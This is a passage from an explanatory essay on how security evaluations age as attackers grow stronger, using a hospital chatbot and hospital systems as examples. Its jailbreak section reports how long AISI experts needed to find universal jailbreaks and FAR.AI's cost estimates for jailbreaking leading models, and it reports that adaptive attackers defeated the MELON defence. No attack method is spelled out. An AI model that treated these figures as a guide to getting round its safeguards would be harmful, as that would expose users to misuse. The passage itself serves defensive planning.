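| 10 | 33.6% | 33.9% | 34.1% |
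| 100 | 63.0% | 63.0% | 63.0% |
| 1,000 | | 92.2% | 63.0% |

At a thousand attempts the predictions differ by 29 percentage points, and at ten thousand the steady rise gives an impossible success rate of 121 per cent. Even between the measured points, the curves give different estimates of the attempts needed for a 50 per cent success rate, 36 and about 20. Finding out which curve is more accurate requires running more attempts.

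### How long experts need to defeat AI safeguards

AISI measures the strength of safeguards by how long its own experts must work to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of malicious request. For two leading models released six months apart, the time needed to get past safeguards against biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to over 7 hours. AISI attributes such gains to developers' work on safeguards. More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack, and general capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance.

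That rise is based on two data points, too few to predict later times. Another fortyfold increase in six months would bring the time to 280 hours, and one more would bring it to 11,200 hours, more than five years of full-time work. In 2026, AISI's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyber misuse, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify the final version. Cyber and biological requests aren't directly comparable, so the six-hour result doesn't show that safeguards got worse.

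The time needed to jailbreak a model varies widely, even among similar models. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) gives 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. He also reports that open-weight models were fifteen times easier to break than closed ones. By late 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

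These times apply to the first attacker. The 10-minute jailbreak used a weakness that was already public, while the 7-hour one needed a new method. If someone published that method, later attackers could repeat the jailbreak in minutes, until the developer blocked it.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research group FAR.AI, instead estimates how much money an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. That figure is a lower bound for attackers using FAR.AI's methods. The actual cost could be $15,000 or $1 million, and an attacker with a better method might pay less than $14,000.

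### Adding a margin

Next year's attackers will probably be stronger than today's, so testers can give their test attacker advantages that real attackers currently lack, such as a larger budget, knowledge of how the defence works or a starting position inside the network. When Nasr and colleagues tested MELON, a defence that runs the model twice and compares its actions, attackers succeeded 76 per cent of the time without knowing the method and 95 per cent of the time when they knew it in full.

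The models in the Zero Energy test had no safeguards, which made them stronger attackers than the public versions. But Help Net Security reports that AISI thinks better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human directing the agent could have improved the results. The simulated network is also small, with no cloud services or real users, so a hospital can't assume the result applies to its own systems.

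For the attack budget, the margin works like extra bits in a key. If a defence withstands budget B, real attackers spend b, and the same money buys twice as much attacking power every d months, the margin lasts for

T = d × log₂(B / b) months.

Suppose a hospital's chatbot withstands $14,000 of attacks and the hospital expects attackers to spend $1,000. That margin of 3.8 doublings lasts about 23 months if the doubling time d is six months, and 11 months if d is three. The hospital also has to keep checking d, because estimates of it can change within months, as AISI's did for cyber tasks.

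The formula covers only attackers who scale up existing methods. A new kind of jailbreak can defeat the chatbot for a few dollars the day after the test, just as a faster attack on a cipher can make extra key bits useless. A larger margin gives no protection against a new method, so the hospital also needs to know when to test again.

### When to test again

An expiry date is the simplest rule for deciding when to retest, but attackers don't improve on a fixed schedule. A hospital can also retest whenever a stronger AI model comes out, somebody publishes a relevant attack, or its own system changes. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in effect applied this kind of rule when it declared older risk analyses outdated after the Zero Energy result.

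A trigger based on measured failures can come too late. Pendlebury and colleagues relied on verdicts from antivirus programs, which take about a year to settle. A hospital relying on such verdicts might learn in 2027 that its detector began failing in 2026. The detector's uncertainty is available immediately, without anyone having to label apps. In one experiment, the researchers set aside apps for which a detector had low confidence, and for both detectors tested, they set aside more in the second year than in the first. This signal won't reveal an attack that the detector confidently mistakes for something harmless.

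Triggers are easier to choose if the hospital has written down why it believes the system is safe. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that AI developers could already write rudimentary ones, but leaves open when and how to update them after deployment. One answer is a dynamic safety case, whose owner chooses a warning sign for each assumption and, when a sign appears, reassesses the parts of the argument that depend on that assumption.

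For the hospital's chatbot, part of such a case might look like this:

| Assumption | Warning sign | What the hospital does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An expert needs at least seven hours to get past the guard | Someone publishes a working jailbreak | Updates the guard and measures the time again |
| $1,000 buys an attacker no more than it did at the last test | The price of a comparable AI model halves | Recalculates how long the margin lasts |
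| New prompts resemble those in the guard's training data | The guard is unsure about more prompts than usual | Has staff check a sample |
| The chatbot can't open patients' records | A supplier adds a new function | Repeats the whole test |

The thresholds need to be set carefully. If the hospital repeats every test whenever a new model comes out, its staff may have little time for other work, and they may start to ignore the warning signs. If it waits for a confirmed break-in, the safety case is no better than an ordinary incident report. An assumption that nobody wrote down has no warning sign, so the safety case can miss the same attacks that the testers failed to imagine.

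The hospital also has to decide in advance whether the chatbot stays in service during a retest. The decision depends on how much damage an attack could do in the meantime, as does the length of a grace period. A chatbot that only gives out visiting hours can keep running for the three weeks a retest might take. One that can change prescriptions should probably lose that function until the new results are in.

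## Whether attackers do keep getting stronger, and whether defenders must act first

Preparing for attackers who don't exist yet costs money that a hospital could spend on patients. The case for doing it rests on five premises:

1. The attacks available to attackers get more powerful over time.
2. Attackers use what is available to them.
3. They don't lose what they have gained.
4. Defenders don't keep pace.
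5. A defender who waits for an attack before responding acts too late.

The evidence for these is uneven, and a premise that holds for one of the hospital's systems may fail for another.

### How soon attackers exploit a new flaw

Attackers have been exploiting software flaws sooner, according to figures from Google's threat analysts reported in Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. On average, exploitation began 63 days after the patch in 2018, one day before it in 2024, and an estimated seven days before it in 2025. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) concludes that attackers now routinely exploit flaws before a patch exists.

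The average time from patch to exploitation can be negative even when most attacks come after the patch. If attackers exploit three flaws ten days after the patch and a fourth 58 days before it, the average is minus seven days. Mandiant (2026), Google's incident-response business, also bases its report's metrics on its own investigations of targeted attacks, so the cases are unusual.

The company VulnCheck counts from the day a flaw's entry appears in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 2026*, reported 884 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in 2025. Attackers had used 29 per cent of them on or before publication day, up from 23.6 per cent in 2024. In the first half of 2026 the share fell back to 23.4 per cent, according to Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, but the median time from publication to exploitation also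 fell, from 120 days to 80. The counts in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) help to explain how both could happen:

| Age of the flaw at first known exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unpublished, or published that day | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1–31 days | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32–365 days | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| Over a year | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |

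Attackers exploited about 38 per cent of the flaws within a month of publication in 2025, and about 39 per cent in 2026. The median fell mainly because fewer of the flaws were more than a year old. A hospital that patches everything within a month was therefore hardly worse off in 2026 than in 2025.

The CVE publication date only approximates when a flaw became public. Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine (*Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*, 2026) that some flaws appeared in public advisories. If an advisory came before the CVE entry, defenders had more warning than the figures indicate.

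Counts of exploited flaws vary widely by source. For the first half of 2026, VulnCheck lists 495 newly exploited flaws, while Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) lists 239 and puts the US government's list at 82. A longer list may just mean better detection. VulnCheck's list has grown since 2024 partly because firms that protect WordPress websites began registering many more flaws in plugins. Rapid7 (2026) reports that attacks on newly disclosed high-severity flaws rose from 71 to 146 in 2025, whereas VulnCheck found that early exploitation held steady.

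All these companies sell security services or data, and most gain if customers believe attackers are speeding up. VulnCheck's interest is slightly different, because it sells information about which flaws to fix first, and that information is worth more if most flaws can wait.

The timing data is evidence of a large change since 2018, but not of a steady acceleration into 2026. AI models' rapid improvement in cyber tests is better evidence that available capability is rising, though those tests don't measure what attackers do with it.

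### Attackers who keep using old exploits

Flashpoint found public or working exploit code for about 4,100 (19 per cent) of the 21,667 flaws disclosed in the first half of 2026. It saw attackers using 239 flaws, some of which were probably disclosed earlier. VulnCheck (2026) tracked more than 14,400 exploits for flaws catalogued in 2025, but much of the growth in exploits came from AI-generated code, some of which didn't work.

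Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, explain why so many exploits go unused. Their attacker wants to infect as many machines as possible and doesn't care whose they are. Writing a reliable exploit costs a lot at the start, while reusing one costs almost nothing. If an exploit works on a fraction θ of N machines, and owners patch at rate λ, the number still open to it at time t is

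Nθe^(−λt).

The attacker does best to keep using the old exploit until patching has cut its profits enough to justify writing another. Suppose the exploit works on 100,000 machines and owners patch half of the remaining ones every two months. Allodi and colleagues cite a similar estimate, that patching 90 per cent of vulnerable systems can take more than six months. After a year, about 1,600 machines are left, and a new exploit looks worth writing. At the start, a second exploit for the same version of the program would have added nothing, because it would have reached the same machines.

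They tested the model on records that Symantec's security software collected in 2013. The records covered more than a million computers for up to three years. When a computer was attacked twice, 1,000 days apart, the second attack used the same exploit in about 20 per cent of cases. A repeat attack became more likely to use a new flaw than the old one only after about 800 days. Attackers rarely used two flaws in the same version of a program.

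Internet Explorer 7 was an exception, because attackers used two of its flaws. But the second exploit was essentially the first with the code rearranged and the variables renamed. It took almost no work to write, so it still fits the model of a work-averse attacker. It also suggests that if AI models reduce the work of writing any new exploit to almost nothing, this attacker could become the attacker of ordinary threat models, who can use every flaw.

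The model explained only about a tenth of the variation in the number of machines attacked, and Allodi and colleagues couldn't tell which attacks came from the same people. A shortage of skilled exploit writers might produce a similar pattern. The data is also more than a decade old and comes from one company's customers.

### Whether real attackers compute gradients

Research on adversarial examples often assumes that attackers compute gradients, which measure how small changes to an input affect the model's error. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved gradients or adversarial examples.

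*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* also examines phishing pages from a security company whose detector uses deep learning. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify 9,000 pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the others, the attackers used tricks that had been known for decades. The paper includes screenshots of 100 evasive pages. In a 2021 contest to get past a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team submitted first and the winners last, so the query counts left out much of the effort, which was people's time.

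*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar case for network intrusion detectors. An outsider can't see a deployed detector's gradients and usually can't query it, so simple blind changes to the traffic are more practical than gradient-based attacks.

But the absence of recorded cases is weak evidence. A successful adversarial example may go unnoticed and so never reach an incident database. The 9,000 phishing pages were ones the detector was unsure about, so they exclude any page it confidently accepted. Apruzzese and colleagues answer their own question with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

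An attacker may also get a similar result without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker could try random changes to a file and keep those that work best. A defence that only hides its gradients wouldn't stop this. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied phishing emails that got past every filter at five companies over ten months, and report that sophisticated evasion is becoming more common. They could study only emails that recipients noticed and reported.

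### Targeted attackers

A group that wants a particular hospital's records can't move on to easier victims when its old exploit stops working, but it can study the hospital and prepare a zero-day, an exploit for a flaw that the defenders don't know about. Allodi and colleagues leave such groups out of their model. Such groups account for a small share of attacks, but a hospital with valuable records can't assume that none will target it.

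Criminals use zero-days too. VulnCheck found that 56.4 per cent of the flaws linked to ransomware in 2025 were first discovered through zero-day attacks. About a third still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026, so whoever used them had probably written the code or bought it privately. These percentages are of flaws rather than attacks, and one old flaw may account for far more break-ins than a dozen zero-days. Even so, a hospital that planned only for work-averse attackers would be unprepared for some of the gangs most likely to extort it.

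### What attackers lose

The growth condition fits knowledge better than access, as four common setbacks for attackers show:

| Event | What the attacker loses | What the attacker keeps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The hospital patches a server | One way into that server | The exploit, which still works on unpatched machines |
| A stolen password expires | That account | Copied records, and any other account it has set up |
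| Police seize a gang's servers | Computing power and control of infected machines | The knowledge needed to build replacements |
| Police arrest a gang's programmer | Skills and secrets that nobody else in the gang has | Tools and methods that others have copied |

A patch shrinks B(D), the set of attacks that would defeat the hospital's defence, but leaves the exploit in C(t). The exploit becomes useful again if someone restores the server from an old backup. Flaws can matter long after they become public. VulnCheck counted 111 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in 2025 that had been public for more than four years.

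Arresting a programmer who knows of a flaw is the clearest way to remove that knowledge, provided the programmer has told nobody. If the adversary represents all attackers together, even this loss may be temporary, because another programmer can find the same flaw. Seizing servers does less against a gang with savings, which can rent new ones, but it may do more against a gang whose income came from the seized machines.

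Attackers can stop using a tool without becoming less capable. Cobalt Strike's Beacon, a program for controlling compromised machines, appeared in more than a quarter of Mandiant's investigations in 2021 but only 2 per cent in 2025, according to Help Net Security. That year, Goldvein.Java became the malware Mandiant saw most often. Attackers may have given up Beacon because defenders had learned to recognise it.

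### Whether repair keeps up with discovery

Better tools for finding flaws help both sides. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask who gains when both invest more. Suppose a hospital's software has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender D, at random and independently. Each flaw the attacker finds has a chance of 1 − D/N of being one that the defender missed. As long as neither side has found everything, the expected number of zero-days is

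A × (N − D) / N.

If there are ten flaws and each side finds two, the attacker has on average 1.6 zero-days, or flaws that the defender has missed. The average rises to 2.5 if each side finds five, then falls to 1.6 at eight and zero at ten. Investment by both sides therefore helps the attacker at first, because they rarely find the same flaws, and later helps the defender, who has by then found most of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect automated discovery to follow the same course. The defender gains further if both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws.

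The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime and that the defender neutralises every flaw it finds. Neither is safe to assume in a hospital. Suppose the defender repairs only a fraction q of its discoveries. If both sides find x flaws, the attacker can still use

x × (1 − qx/N)

of them. The table uses ten flaws:

| Flaws each side finds | Usable if the defender repairs all it finds | Usable if it repairs half |
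| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 |

When the defender repairs half or less, the number never starts to fall, and every improvement in discovery tools helps the attacker. AI tools that find flaws therefore benefit the hospital only if suppliers write patches and hospital staff install them.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that repairing flaws is slower than finding them. In April, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which uses its Claude models to find flaws in software. Garrity reports that the company claimed 23,019 findings in May, and that he could trace 126 of them to published CVE entries. More than 150 had passed Anthropic's deadline for disclosure without being published. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) describes a growing "patch gap" among the 1,611 findings in Anthropic's public ledger. These numbers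 don't determine q, because some findings may be duplicates or mistakes, and suppliers can fix a flaw without requesting a CVE entry.

Tenable (2026), which sells tools for managing security flaws and supplied data to Verizon's annual breach report, also sees a widening gap between when flaws are disclosed and when they are fixed. The US cybersecurity agency CISA now recommends fixing the most dangerous flaws within three days. That is hard for a hospital that must keep its scanners in use while staff test the patch.

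So far, attackers don't seem to have gained much from publicly disclosed flaws discovered by AI tools. Garrity found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3 per cent, about the same rate as for all flaws. He told Infosecurity Magazine that frontier models are currently more likely to help defenders (*Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*, 2026).

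His data can't settle the question. It covers flaws that researchers found with AI and reported, but a criminal who finds a flaw with AI has no reason to say how. Many of the flaws were also only a few months old, and attackers often take longer than that to exploit a flaw. The data shows that publishing AI-discovered flaws has not yet caused a wave of attacks, but it doesn't show that defenders are ahead.

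### A defender who learns from each attack

Even if attackers improve and defenders lag, the hospital might do well to wait and see which attacks arrive before responding. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) proved that in some conditions this works almost as well as the best plan made in advance.

They represent a system as a graph in which each edge is a step an attacker can take, such as moving from a web server to a database. The defender divides a budget B among the edges. Money spent on an edge makes it more expensive for the attacker to use, and some edges cost more to defend than others. In each round the attacker, who knows how the defender has divided the budget, chooses a path and collects a reward for each point it reaches.

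The reactive defender starts with no knowledge of the graph and learns about an edge only when an attacker uses it. After each attack, it multiplies the weight of the edges used and divides the budget in proportion to the weights. Suppose two routes are equally hard to defend and each attack multiplies a route's weight by 1.5. After three attacks through remote login and one through email, the weights are 3.375 and 1.5, so remote login gets 69 per cent of the budget. In the actual algorithm the multiplier gradually falls towards 1, which stops the defender from overreacting to the latest attack.

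Barth and colleagues compare this with the best fixed division of the budget, chosen by someone who knows the whole graph. After T attacks, the attacker's average profit against the reactive defender exceeds its profit against the fixed defence by at most

B√(ln|E| / 2T) + B(ln|E| + v)/T,

where |E| is the number of edges and v is the average of 1/w, with w measuring how hard each edge is to defend. For 100 edges with w = 1, the gap is at most 21 per cent of the budget after 100 attacks, 5.4 per cent after 1,000 and 1.6 per cent after 10,000.

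The reactive defender can also do better than a planner who guesses wrong. Suppose a hospital has ten equally exposed systems and only one is worth attacking, but the planner doesn't know which. If the planner divides the budget equally, that system gets a tenth of the protection it could have had, so the attacker's return on spending is ten times as high. A reactive defender soon finds out which system attackers want.

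The theorem covers an attacker who discovers new routes, since the algorithm allows for edges that the defender hadn't seen, but it keeps w fixed and so doesn't cover an attacker for whom every old route becomes easier.

The comparison also assumes the same sequence of attacks against both defences, so the attacker's rewards cancel out and the theorem compares only how much each defence made the attacker spend. A strong fixed defence might have deterred the attacker entirely, but the comparison ignores this. Policy regret, the measure Arora and colleagues used, would take it into account.

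### When there is no next round

Barth and colleagues say their result requires that no single attack be catastrophic and that the defender be able to move its budget without penalty. They accept that a reactive approach is ill-suited to catastrophic attacks, because the defender has no "next round" in which to use what it has learned.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose protecting a system costs c a year, and an unprotected system suffers a loss L in year s, after which the hospital starts paying for protection. Waiting saves c × s and costs L, so it pays only if

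c × s > L.

If protecting the hospital's public website costs $20,000 a year and repairing a defaced page costs $5,000, waiting saves money even if an attack comes after four months. If the same protection covers a system holding psychiatric records, and a leak would do $10 million of harm, waiting is worthwhile only if no attack comes for 500 years. As attackers get stronger, the time until an attack, s, gets shorter, but the hospital would lose little by badly misjudging s for the website and hardly needs to forecast it for the records.

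The hospital can restore the website, but it can't undo the theft of the records. Encrypted traffic that an eavesdropper has already recorded can't be taken back either. An average over 1,000 attacks hides such a loss, because the theorem counts it as one bad round among many.

Reacting also requires the hospital to notice attacks. In the theorem, the defender sees the attacker's path after every round, but a real hospital may not. Google Cloud reports that espionage groups deliberately target routers and remote-access devices, which usually can't run intrusion-detection software. A hospital can't learn from a break-in it never sees, so it has to pay to monitor these devices before it can rely on reacting.

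Waiting also fails when a defender can't move its budget quickly. The hospital can reassign a staff member from the firewall to the database within a day, but switching to new encryption takes years, so it has to start before the old encryption fails.
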